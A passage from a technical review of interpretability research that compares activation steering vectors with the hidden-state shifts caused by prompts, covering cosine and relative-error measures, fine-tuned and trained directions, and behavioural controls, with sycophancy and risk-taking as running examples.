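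Two lists of sports could still give similar shifts without the model working out what the words have in common. Words for sports have similar vectors before the model has processed any context, and attention could mix the earlier words into the last one. Lepori and colleagues found that a single linear transformation of the words' average starting vector predicts the shift well, reaching over 80% of the limit set by word order in most layers. This fits their account, in which the model emphasizes features that are generally useful for finding what words have in common, but it also shows how much of the shift depends on the words' meanings.

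Words that begin with the same letter would make a stricter test because their meanings are unrelated. Lepori and colleagues had 25 such categories, and the models raised the probability of other words with the same first letter. If disjoint lists of words beginning with "b" produced similar shifts, similarity of meaning could not explain the similarity between the shifts.

In a steering test, adding the average of five shifts to Gemma-2-2B made other words from the category more likely and words from outside it less likely. Vectors for other categories and random vectors had little effect. This shows that the direction matters for the model's output, but a vector that merely mixed several sports would probably also make other sports more likely.

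### Directions from contrasting texts

The letters in the four-part example contain no instruction or demonstration. If people wrote them, neither a prompt nor a model's habits could have shaped them. If a model wrote them after being told to flatter, the instruction still shaped their content.

Lepori and colleagues made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. For each category, they averaged the starting vectors of words inside it and subtracted the average for words outside it, without using a list. They then tested whether categories with similar directions also had similar shifts, because cosine is not a sensible way to compare directions from before the first layer with shifts from the middle of the model. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.42.

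The same approach would suit a study of many traits. If sycophancy and agreeableness have similar directions in letters, they should also have similar shifts under instructions. A researcher could test this even if the letters and instructions occupy different parts of the hidden state. Word lists give weaker evidence than letters and instructions would, though, because the lists drew on the same words used to make the category directions.

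Li and colleagues compared hidden states under personality prompts with hidden states under steering with vectors made from contrasting examples of each trait. In the layers they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between the two were 0.11 to 0.20. The cosines between a system prompt alone and the same system prompt followed by sample dialogues were 0.83 to 0.92. They take the gap as evidence that prompting and steering work through different pathways. But both conditions in the second comparison include the same system prompt, which guarantees much of their similarity. A fairer comparison would use sample dialogues without the system prompt.

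### Directions from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning puts the behavior into the weights, so the original and fine-tuned models can read identical prompts with no instruction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* averages the differences between the two models' hidden states over the tokens of each prompt, then over prompts. It uses no generated answers, so the resulting vector, unlike a persona vector, can't contain a difference between two sets of answers.

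Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in some cases fine-tuning changes the hidden states in nearly the same way for every token. If the change were different for every token, the average would be of little use. They studied models that use patterns in their training data to answer quite different questions. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without ever telling it which option was risky. Afterwards, the model could identify itself as risk-seeking.

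The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the tasks they examined, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions, so its construction did not force this result. Adding the average direction to the original model reproduced some of the trained behavior, but less reliably than the adapter did.

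Such a direction would be a good match for the prompt "take risks". The training examples never name the behavior, yet the direction seems to represent it. For the model trained to choose safe options, Wang and colleagues found that the tokens the direction favored most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

A fine-tuning direction can still make the comparison circular if the training answers were generated with the same prompt. For example, a researcher might give the original model the prompt "be sycophantic", then fine-tune a copy on its flattering answers with the prompt removed. The copy would learn to behave as if the prompt were there, so agreement between the prompt's shift and the fine-tuning direction would be evidence of little more than successful training. Using answers written by people avoids this problem, and using answers from another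 model under a different prompt reduces it.

Fine-tuning also changes more than the trait. If all the flattering answers are long, the direction will include length. A second copy, fine-tuned on frank answers of the same length to the same questions, would be a better baseline than the original model because it would cancel the general effects of fine-tuning on those questions.

### Directions trained by gradient descent

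Instead of training weights and then subtracting hidden states, a researcher can train the vector itself. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe the usual procedure. The model's weights stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the vector v in small steps to make a target answer y to question x more probable. It minimizes

−log p(y | x, with h replaced by h + αv)

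summed over many questions and answers. Researchers have usually chosen the strength α separately for each vector after training, while Bao and colleagues train it together with v.

This method doesn't subtract activations, so the vector and the prompt can't share a baseline. They don't have to share an instruction or a template either. But the vector does depend on the target answers. As with fine-tuning, if the prompt under test produced those answers, the vector was trained to imitate that prompt.

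A vector trained on independent answers is an appealing comparison because it starts from only the desired behavior, but training can produce very different vectors for the same behavior. Wang and colleagues showed this with a task in which the model learns what a codename such as "City 12345" stands for. If the city is London, the expected vector is the hidden state for "London" minus the one for "City 12345", and that vector works well in early layers.

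But the trained vectors had very low cosines with these expected vectors. In a similar task with codenames for numerical functions, a trained vector was no closer to the expected vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Even vectors trained for the same function, with only the random seed changed, had low cosines with each other. Someone who compared one of these vectors with the shift from a prompt that names the function could easily get a cosine near zero and conclude that prompts work differently, even though the cosine with a vector from a second training run would have been about as low.

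### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is general. They start from the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. For a small steering vector, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the vector:

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

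J is a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the hidden state on each logit. Suppose some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector v changes its direction without changing the output. Adding any multiple of v₀ also leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v.

If later layers in the toy model from the beginning read only the first entry of the hidden state, the steering vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is 0. More generally, if two vectors share an effective part of length 1 and have orthogonal inert parts of length 3, their cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though they have the same effect. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two vectors have different effects.

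The mathematics is sound, but it does not show how much of a real steering vector is inert. J differs from prompt to prompt, so an inert direction must be inert for all of them. A hidden state has a few thousand entries and a model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so an exactly inert direction need not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions are nearly inert because hidden states vary noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, they acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions along which hidden states barely vary are the ones later layers ignore. They also used only 200 prompts, with one hidden state per prompt, so they could not have found more than 199 directions.

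Their experiments cover five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. In the main experiment, they added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector. The trait scores of the answers changed little, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This shows that steering tolerates some extra noise, but not that perpendicular vectors steer equally well, because even when the added vector is as long as the steering vector, their sum still has a cosine of 0.71 with the steering vector.

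A second experiment comes closer to testing that claim. For each trait, it compared the difference in means with the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with them produced trait scores that differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. If both vectors steer well, this is good evidence for the argument. But two vectors that barely affected the trait would also produce similar scores, so the scores also need to be compared with scores without steering.

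They also measured the logits, and geometry predicts most of the result. They divided the change caused by adding a perpendicular vector to v by the change caused by replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they took as a sign that perpendicular additions are less disruptive. But adding the perpendicular vector moves the hidden state by the length of v, while replacing v moves it by about √2 times as much, so the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if every direction mattered equally. All five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

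The perpendicular vectors changed other things about the output while leaving the trait score alone. In Qwen, adding one changed the logits by 41 to 118 units, about as much as adding the steering vector had (44 to 113). Two vectors can therefore be equivalent by one measure and clearly different by another. For example, a test that counted only whether an answer was an antonym, in any language, would have missed the difference between Opiełka and colleagues' English and French function vectors.

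The training runs in Wang and colleagues' study are better evidence that different directions can serve the same purpose. Like Nguyen and colleagues' BBH vector, they show that low cosine similarity alone doesn't prove different mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues have a stronger case for different mechanisms because they also tested which heads affect the answers, and adding an inert component to a vector would not change which heads those are.

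The objection doesn't weaken the evidence from a high cosine. Unrelated inert parts lower the cosine between two vectors, so they would make a high cosine between independently made vectors more surprising. It is hard to tell whether a cosine of, say, 0.2 is high, but for trained vectors a researcher can easily check by training the vector several times from different random starting points and computing the cosines between the results. If these average 0.1, and the vectors differ only in unrelated inert parts, each can have a cosine of at most √0.1, or 0.32, with the part they share. A cosine of 0.2 with the prompt's shift would then be well over half the maximum.

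Averaging the runs raises that maximum. If each run's vector has an effective part of length 1 and an inert part of length 3, averaging ten runs keeps the effective part and shrinks the inert part to 3/√10, or 0.95. The vector's highest possible cosine with the effective direction rises from 0.32 to 0.73. The researcher should check that the averaged vector still steers the model. If it doesn't, the vectors from different runs probably produce the behavior in different ways, and there may be no single direction for the prompt's effect to match.

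## Comparing shifts token by token

A vector made from a prompt is bound to agree with that prompt's average shift, but the average leaves the individual tokens free. Suppose an instruction shifts four tokens of an answer by 4, 0, 0 and 0 along one direction. The mean shift is 1, so the difference-in-means vector has a length of 1 and a cosine of exactly 1 with the mean. Adding this vector at every token still gets every token wrong:

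| Token | Shift from the instruction | Shift from steering | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Computing a cosine for each token wouldn't reveal the problem. The first token's shift has a cosine of 1 with the vector, and the other three shifts are zero, so their cosines are undefined. A useful test must also compare lengths. A vector can fail such a test even on the prompt and answer it was computed from.

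The method for computing persona vectors averages over tokens, so an instruction that strongly affects a few words could produce the same vector as one that slightly affects every word.

### Prompting as an intervention on each token

Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a kind of steering that the model carries out itself. If h_i is the unprompted state of answer token i, and δ_i is the shift at that token, then:

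prompted state of token i = h_i + δ_i

This equation holds for any prompt, because δ_i is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Calling prompting "a form of activation steering" in this sense therefore only restates the definition. It becomes a testable claim only with the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that every shift lies along a single direction (δ_i = c_i z) and that all the shifts have equal length. If the shifts also point the same way along z, these assumptions turn the equation into h_i + αz, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector. The shifts of 4, 0, 0 and 0 satisfy only the single-direction assumption, and equally long shifts in unrelated directions satisfy only the equal-length one.

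The equal-length assumption fails in all three models and for all the traits that Heyman and Vandeputte tested, not just for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. Shifts were larger at the ends of sentences and at "branching points", their term for places where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. They show this word by word for only two answers, so the evidence that shifts vary in length is stronger than the evidence for where they are larger.

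They also measured each layer's contribution by replacing the instruction's hidden states in only one layer at a time. Some layers had almost no effect, except at the first few tokens of the question. These layers alternated with others that affected many tokens, and the most strongly affected tokens were fairly consistent across layers. The way researchers build steering vectors doesn't force this result, since an instruction could have shifted every token equally.

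To allow for uneven shifts, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the token's own hidden state:

steered state of token i = h_i + α λ(h_i) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training sets the direction z, the weights w and the number b. The idea is plausible because a token's hidden state helps determine how much it attends to the instruction. One version of the resulting prompt steering replacement (PSR) model acts at a single layer, and another acts at every layer. Some of these models were trained to minimize the squared difference between their hidden states and the prompted ones, and others to make the prompted answers more probable. For comparison, constant vectors were trained in the same ways.

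### Relative error

To measure how closely a method imitates a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte use the relative error. If steering shifts token i by s_i, then:

relative error = ‖δ_i − s_i‖ / ‖δ_i‖

A method that imitates the prompt's shift perfectly scores 0, and an unsteered model scores 1 because its s_i is zero. A method that scores above 1 leaves the model further from the prompted state than no steering would.

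The relative error is stricter than the cosine. If s_i is r times as long as δ_i and the two have a cosine of c, the relative error is √(1 + r² − 2rc). A vector with exactly the right length and a cosine of 0.5 therefore has a relative error of 1, the same as no steering, even though a cosine of 0.5 looks very high in 4,096 dimensions. Shortening the vector to half the length of the shift reduces the error only to 0.87. Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of at least 0.44. Steering gives a lower error than no steering only when r is less than 2c, so a vector with a low cosine easily has an error above 1 if the engineer adds it at high strength.

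The score also depends on how one averages it. Suppose the four shifts are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which still average 1. A constant vector of length 1 has a relative error of 0.73 at the first token and 9 at each of the others, for an average of 6.9. Dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the shifts' squared lengths and taking the square root gives only 0.84. The average of 6.9 comes almost entirely from tokens that the instruction hardly affects. Heyman and Vandeputte write the ratio for a single token and then average over prompted answers, which may give such tokens a lot of weight. Reporting both averages would show how much this matters.

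Their main example is sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For methods that steer at one layer, the relative error was above 1 at that layer and fell below 1 in later layers. The other models and traits showed similar trends. So at the steering layer, where engineers usually compare a vector with a prompt, the steered hidden states were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered states were.

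Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers from an unusual state to its default behavior. But the error could also fall without any recovery, because a prompt's shift grows as more layers add to it. Suppose a steering vector of length 10 is added at a layer where the prompt's shift has length 4 in the same direction. The relative error is 6/4 = 1.5. If the shift grows to 8 in that direction a few layers later and the vector is unchanged, the error is 2/8 = 0.25. The vector is too long for the layer where it is added but about right for a later one. This is quite likely for single-layer methods, because they have to add at one layer what the prompt adds over many.

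Growth can't be the whole explanation, though. In the two answers that Heyman and Vandeputte show word by word, they applied a constant vector at layer 16, but by layer 26 its effect varied from token to token and had started to resemble the prompt's pattern. If the later layers had merely carried the vector along, its effect would have stayed equal at every token, so those layers must have responded to it differently at different tokens.

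### Equivalent instructions as a reference level

A relative error of 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing how closely anything could be expected to match the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte provide a reference level by comparing the five instructions that ask for a trait. They measure the relative error between the shifts that different instructions cause in the same text. This is a good idea because it shows how much the hidden states vary when only the wording of the instruction changes.

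The all-layer PSR model trained on squared error beat this reference from layer 10 onward in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Steering with it brought the hidden states closer to those under one sycophancy instruction than using a different sycophancy instruction did. Much of this result, which Heyman and Vandeputte find surprising, follows from the training. Training minimized the squared distance to the prompted states, which is the same distance that the relative error measures. The training answers also came from the same five instructions. The evaluation used 20 new questions but apparently no new instructions, and a claim about the trait needs a test on instructions held out from training.

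The four-part example shows how much difference this could make. There, a sycophancy instruction's shift has a trait part of length 1, a generic part of length 2 and a wording part of length 2, for a total length of 3. Leaving out the noise, its relative errors are:

| What the researcher compares with one sycophancy instruction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 |
| A formality instruction | √10/3 = 1.05 |
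| Another sycophancy instruction | √8/3 = 0.94 |
| The average of four other sycophancy instructions | √5/3 = 0.75 |
| The average of all five, including this one | √3.2/3 = 0.60 |

Averaging all five shifts at each token gives an error of 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the equivalent instruction. Part of that advantage is circular, because the average includes the instruction under test. Leaving it out raises the error to 0.75, which is still below 0.94 because averaging reduces the effect of any one wording. Beating a single equivalent instruction is therefore an easy test for a model trained on several. A fairer test would train the PSR model on four instructions, test it on the fifth, and compare its error with that of the four instructions' average shift.

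The formality instruction in the table scores almost the same as the second sycophancy instruction. In a real study, that would mean the equivalent prompts were close for reasons that had little to do with sycophancy. An unrelated instruction is as useful a control for token-by-token comparisons as for cosines.

A PSR model can still fail to match the shifts it was trained to imitate, because it has only one direction per layer and a very simple rule for the strength. Heyman and Vandeputte found that for several types of formatting instructions, training barely reduced the squared error, which suggests that the shifts did not lie along a single direction. Some of these instructions contain details that vary, such as the number of sections to write, and one direction with one strength can hardly represent them all. The good match for persona traits is therefore evidence that a single direction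 per layer describes those prompts reasonably well, at least for the instructions used in training.

### Similar hidden states from different vectors

Constant vectors trained on squared error also came close to the prompted states when they acted at every layer. But they had low cosine similarity with the directions that the all-layer PSR model learned at the same layers, even from the early middle layers on, where both methods matched the prompt well.

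Two steering methods can add different vectors at a layer and still produce the same shift, because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose a prompt's shift reaches (4, 4) after two layers. One method adds (4, 0) at the first layer and (0, 4) at the second, while another adds them in the opposite order. After the second layer, both have reproduced the prompt's shift exactly, although the vectors they added at that layer are perpendicular. In a real model, the layers in between also transform what earlier steering added, so many more combinations of vectors can produce the same state.

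Here the hidden states are similar, unlike with the inert directions discussed earlier, where two vectors leave the model in different states that happen to produce the same output. A researcher who compares only the vectors would conclude that the two methods work differently, but the resulting states would suggest that they do much the same thing. The states are the better choice for comparing steering with a prompt, because a prompt has no steering vector of its own.

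Single-layer vectors were more similar to each other than all-layer vectors were, and nearly perpendicular to the all-layer ones. The difference-in-means vector most resembled the directions from PSR models trained on squared error, as expected, since both came from prompted answers. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying what a prompt does at one layer by replacing its effect at that layer alone with a vector while the rest of the model still runs with the prompt, so that the vector can't compensate for other layers.

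### Matching a prompt inside one attention head

The measurements so far come from trained approximations. The exact match that Zhu and Zhu proved for a single attention head comes from an explicit formula instead. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which depends on how well that token's key matches the current token's query. It then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values:

output = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

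Suppose someone appends a prompt token p after the last input token t. If t has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and p has a weight of 3 and a value of 6, together they contribute a total weight of 4 and a weighted average value of (2 + 18)/4 = 5 to the head. Without p, the head would produce the same output if t had a weight of 4 and a value of 5.

Zhu and Zhu construct a displacement r, to be added to t's hidden state, that has this effect:

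r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] (h_p − h_t) + βz

In the example, the first term moves t three quarters of the way toward p's hidden state, which changes t's value from 2 to 5. The vector z is a direction that affects how much attention t receives but not its value, and the number β sets the weight to 4. The theorem requires such a direction to exist, which is a mild condition because a head's values have far fewer entries than a hidden state, so most directions don't affect them.

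The other assumptions are more restrictive. The proof assumes that all other hidden states stay fixed and that the same token does the attending in both cases. It covers only one head at one layer, and it leaves out normalization and the encoding of word order. With several heads, a single displacement has to work for all of them, and an exact solution may not exist. Zhu and Zhu say they have not shown that prompting and steering are equivalent in a whole model.

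The match holds by construction because r contains h_p. It also extends to other attending tokens whose queries differ only in directions perpendicular to two particular vectors. Each further prompt token can add another constraint. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the family of queries with an exact match shrank as the number of prompt or steered tokens grew, and the errors in the head's output tended to increase. These tests used the model's real attention computation, including the steps the proof omits. The results suggest that one fixed displacement is a poorer substitute for a long instruction than for a single word.

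Zhu and Zhu then compared r with a separately estimated direction. To find r, they appended a short safety instruction to each of 100 inputs and solved for a displacement that matched the instruction's effect across all heads at the first generated token. The other direction was a difference in means between 100 harmless and 100 harmful training texts. The cosines between the two directions were positive at every layer they evaluated. The difference in means used neither the instruction nor its hidden states, so the construction did not guarantee this result.

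Zhu and Zhu call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix. The weaker wording is more appropriate because there was no control instruction. If an appended sentence about politeness gave similar cosines with the safety direction, the agreement would have little to do with safety. Whether the comparison is circular also depends on the task. For two answer-formatting tasks, they computed the direction by subtracting problems without the format instruction from the same problems with it, so comparing that direction with the instruction's effect would have been largely circular.

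Another of their results helps explain how a constant vector can be wrong at every token and still work. Adding a vector at several tokens with strength λ affects a head in about the same way as adding it at one token j with strength:

β = λ × (total attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on token j)

This holds when the vector itself barely changes how the head divides its attention. In the example from the start of the section, the constant vector adds 1 at each of four tokens and the instruction adds 4 at the first. These shifts differ at every token, but they have the same effect on the head's output at a later token that attends equally to all four. If the later token puts 70% of its attention on the first token, it receives 2.8 from the instruction and only 1 from the constant vector. Zhu and Zhu checked the formula by comparing weak steering at 128 positions with stronger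 steering at one. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the closest match in the head's output.

A large relative error at individual tokens doesn't prove that steering fails to reproduce the information that later layers use from those tokens. It helps to also report the error at a later layer, where attention has already combined information from different tokens.

### Steered states that no prompt can reach

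Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under their assumptions, a steered hidden state has probability 1 of differing from every state that any prompt could produce. This looks like a much stronger objection.

Prompts are discrete. One can list all possible prompts, and each produces a single hidden state at a given layer and token, so the reachable states are separate points in a continuous space. To match a prompt's effect, a steering vector would have to move the state from one of these points exactly onto another, which has probability zero for a random vector. Mishra and colleagues show that the same holds for a difference-in-means vector, even though it comes from the model's own hidden states, provided that each contrasting set has at least two prompts and that their lengths and words vary. They also consider a vector chosen to produce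 a match at one token, and even then the states almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, randomly initialized weights, and a finite amount of gradient descent training. It also treats hidden states as exact real numbers. Computers round them, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover the coarser rounding used to compress models.

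A steering vector can still have a high cosine with a prompt's shift when no prompt exactly reproduces the steered state. A randomly chosen real number is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Suppose steering shifts a hidden state by (1, 1) and the nearest prompt shifts it by (1.001, 1). No prompt reaches the steered state, yet the two shifts have a cosine above 0.999999. The theorem doesn't give a minimum distance between steered states and those that prompts can reach, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

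Proving that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered hidden state also doesn't distinguish steering from rewording. The proof builds on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same hidden state. By that standard, no other prompt, not even a close paraphrase, can exactly reproduce the effect of "be sycophantic", but this doesn't mean the paraphrase works by a different mechanism.

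Mishra and colleagues' experiments measure distances, but they restrict which prompts could match. In one test, an algorithm went through a steered text from the beginning and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position. It failed at the first token for every prompt and model. An instruction affects the tokens after it, and the search didn't allow one before the first token, so the failure doesn't show how close an ordinary instruction could come to a match.

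Another test put up to 64 demonstrations of the steered behavior before the question. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of demonstrations grew. This rules out an exact match for those prompts, but distance is a poor measure of whether prompting and steering shift the states in a shared direction. In the four-part example, suppose steering adds only the trait part, of length 1, so that an unprompted state is at a distance of 1 from the steered state. A prompt that supplies the whole trait part moves the state along the steering vector by exactly the right amount, but it also adds generic and wording parts, which increase the distance to √8, or about 2.83. Projecting the demonstrations' shifts onto the steering vector would have tested directly for a shared direction.

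Researchers can also search for text that approximates steering. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, short suffixes were fitted to a vector for answering in German. They brought the hidden states closer to the steered ones without matching them, and made models answer in German nearly as reliably as the vector did. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) describes a search for fluent prompts that move a model away from an unwanted persona direction. Both methods select text for its agreement with the vector, so that agreement is not evidence that ordinary prompts use the same direction.

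## Testing the direction against behaviour

A cosine between a steering vector and a prompt's shift compares two sets of hidden states, which may come from the same runs of the model. An engineer can test the vector's label on a new run by adding the vector while the model answers a plain question, then reading the answer. If a "sycophancy vector" makes the model write more commas but no more flattery, it captured the wrong thing, even if its cosine is high.

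Behavioural tests can still become circular. A researcher may tune the steering layer and strength on the same questions that give the final score, or use one judge both to select the answers used to build the vector and to grade the steered answers. The score may also rise without the model showing the trait, for example because the model writes longer answers or says "yes" more often.

Three kinds of test help compare a vector with a prompt. Adding the vector without the prompt shows what the vector does. Removing the vector's direction while the prompt is present shows how far the prompt's effect depends on that direction. Using projections onto the direction to predict which of several similar prompts will work best shows whether the direction tracks real differences between them.

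### Which behavior the vector produces

A forum post from August 2026 shows why a rise in the target score isn't enough. The experimenters gave Llama-3.2-3B examples of shifting a month by a fixed number, k. With k = 3, for example, November becomes February. They used Todd and colleagues' method to compute a function vector for each k from 0 to 11. They did this six times, each time drawing the examples from a different set of months. Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated the same few months.

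The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the task from the examples, and vectors computed from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 for the full set and at least 0.99 for the narrow sets. Adding even the worst vectors to queries without examples raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

With vectors from the narrow sets, the model mostly gave a month next to the one in the query, whatever k was. The experimenters measured this with a margin, the share of outputs that were correct minus the share that were neighboring months. A margin of +1 means the model always shifts by k, and −1 means it always gives a neighbor. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the correct answer is the queried month or one of its neighbors.

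| Months in the examples | Average number of different months per prompt | Accuracy from examples on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

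The accuracy check did not reveal the problem because it averaged over all twelve shifts. Getting shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right and the other nine wrong would give 3/12, or 0.25, close to the measured accuracy. The split-half check did not reveal the problem either, because it tests only whether both halves of the data give the same vector. A component common to all twelve shifts made up 80% to 95% of the vectors, so the two halves could agree almost perfectly while carrying little information about k.

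The prompts and the vectors also had different effects. With the examples in its context, the model shifted by k, even for months not in the examples. Vectors from the same prompts made it name the next or previous month instead, and none of 672 combinations of layer and strength produced a positive margin. The post suggests that a few repeated months leave the task ambiguous, so the vector captures the more familiar task of naming a neighboring month. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model shifted by k when given the same examples in context.

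The evidence comes from a single forum post about one model, one family of tasks and one way of making vectors. Hendel and colleagues' method gave negative margins even with all 12 months, so it couldn't serve as a second test. Even so, a researcher should write down which other behaviors could be mistaken for the intended one, and score cases where those behaviors and the intended one differ. For sycophancy, one such behavior is plain agreement. If a user writes "My poem is terrible, isn't it?", agreement and flattery require opposite answers.

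What a model says about itself can likewise differ from what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) tested nine ways of making a risk-taking vector in four models. The paper measured what the models reported in two questionnaires and how much risk they took in two games. To count as an effect, a change had to be more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

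Vectors made from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed play in none of the 40 combinations for the games. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations and had little effect on the questionnaires. If a researcher tested a sycophancy vector by asking the model whether it was sycophantic, a positive result might be no evidence of how the model treats users.

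Only vectors made from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", often changed both. Kocielnik and colleagues then removed twelve directions for surface cues, such as choosing large numbers, from these vectors. The vectors kept only 32% of their effect on play, compared with 74% for vectors made from the model's choices. So a vector made from "flip as many cards as possible" may largely represent large numbers, although choosing a large number is also part of taking a risk in that game.

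Adding any vector can change the score, so controls are necessary. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares persona vectors with random vectors and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the two sets of answers. For sycophancy, these controls lowered the judge's score in 8 of 10 comparisons, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. The unsteered score is therefore not always the right baseline.

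### Vectors that favor one answer

A vector can also raise the target score by making one answer more likely, whatever the question. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found this in a vector that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. It almost always answered that the statement followed, so it got nearly all the valid inferences right but missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

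They computed the steering vector as the difference in means between the model's successes and failures. Nearly all the successes were valid inferences and nearly all the failures were contradictions, so the two sets also differed in the correct label, and the vector almost certainly captured that difference. When they steered only on the contradiction problems, accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%.

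The Cross-Rule Transfer test adds the vector while the model works on a kind of problem it already solves at least 95% of the time. A real repair should not lower accuracy on these problems, but accuracy on 500 valid inferences fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

Other checks led to the same conclusion. Directly raising the output score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering, on the original problems and on three other reasoning benchmarks. Steering only at the token where the model commits to a label produced the full improvement, while steering only during its written reasoning produced none.

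The drop to 40.4% is for one steering strength, 1.5. Yuan and Vlachos write that no weaker setting fixes the contradictions without damaging the other rules. But their comparison of strengths lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5. If those figures are right, a weaker vector might have passed the test.

The test is easy to adapt to sycophancy. Some questions should include no opinion from the user. A sycophancy vector should not change the model's accuracy on these questions, whereas a general push toward "yes" would lower it. In the questions that do include an opinion, the flattering answer should be "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise.

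### Steering no harder than the prompt does

Even a vector that produces the right behavior may not be the direction the model uses when prompted. *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports that steering vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behavior in Gemma-2-2B-IT. But these vectors were almost perpendicular to the features for the same concepts in a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features.

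Steering strength is one reason for such mismatches. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a published sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when a model reads about something it doesn't know. Earlier researchers had steered with this feature by adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and the model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown entities. When Che and Li kept the feature within the range it takes on ordinary inputs, steering hardly changed how often the model declined.

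A comparison with a prompt should therefore steer by the same amount that the prompt shifts the projection. In the toy example, the sycophancy instruction raised question 1's projection from 2.12 to 4.95. Adding 2.83 along the steering vector tests whether a change of that size is enough to produce flattery. Adding 30 might make the model flatter every user, but through effects that the instruction never has.

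### Removing the direction while the prompt is present

The opposite test keeps the instruction in the context and takes away its effect along the vector. If u is the vector scaled to length 1 and q is the projection that the same token has without the instruction, the edited state is:

h′ = h + (q − h·u)u

For question 1, this changes the prompted state from (4, 3) to (2, 1), whose projection is again 2.12. Directional ablation, the more common method, sets the projection to zero and would give (0.5, −0.5). That removes more than the instruction added, so a loss of flattery might come from damage to the model's normal state.

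The result is easiest to read as a fraction of the prompt's effect:

fraction removed = (score with prompt − score with prompt and removal) / (score with prompt − score without prompt)

If the sycophancy score is 20 without the instruction, 80 with it, and 50 with it after the direction is removed, the direction accounts for half of the instruction's effect by this measure.

Removal can understate a direction's role. Suppose the instruction moves the model along two directions, either of which is enough to cause flattery. Removing one changes nothing, although the model uses both. To deal with this, Che and Li add a second test called downstream rescue. They disrupt the behavior with an edit early in the model, restore the direction's usual value later on, and see how much of the behavior returns. Restoring either direction would bring back the flattery in this example. If both directions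 were necessary, removal would show a large effect and rescue would show none, so Che and Li take the larger result as their measure of use. (This will overstate use slightly when both results are noisy.)

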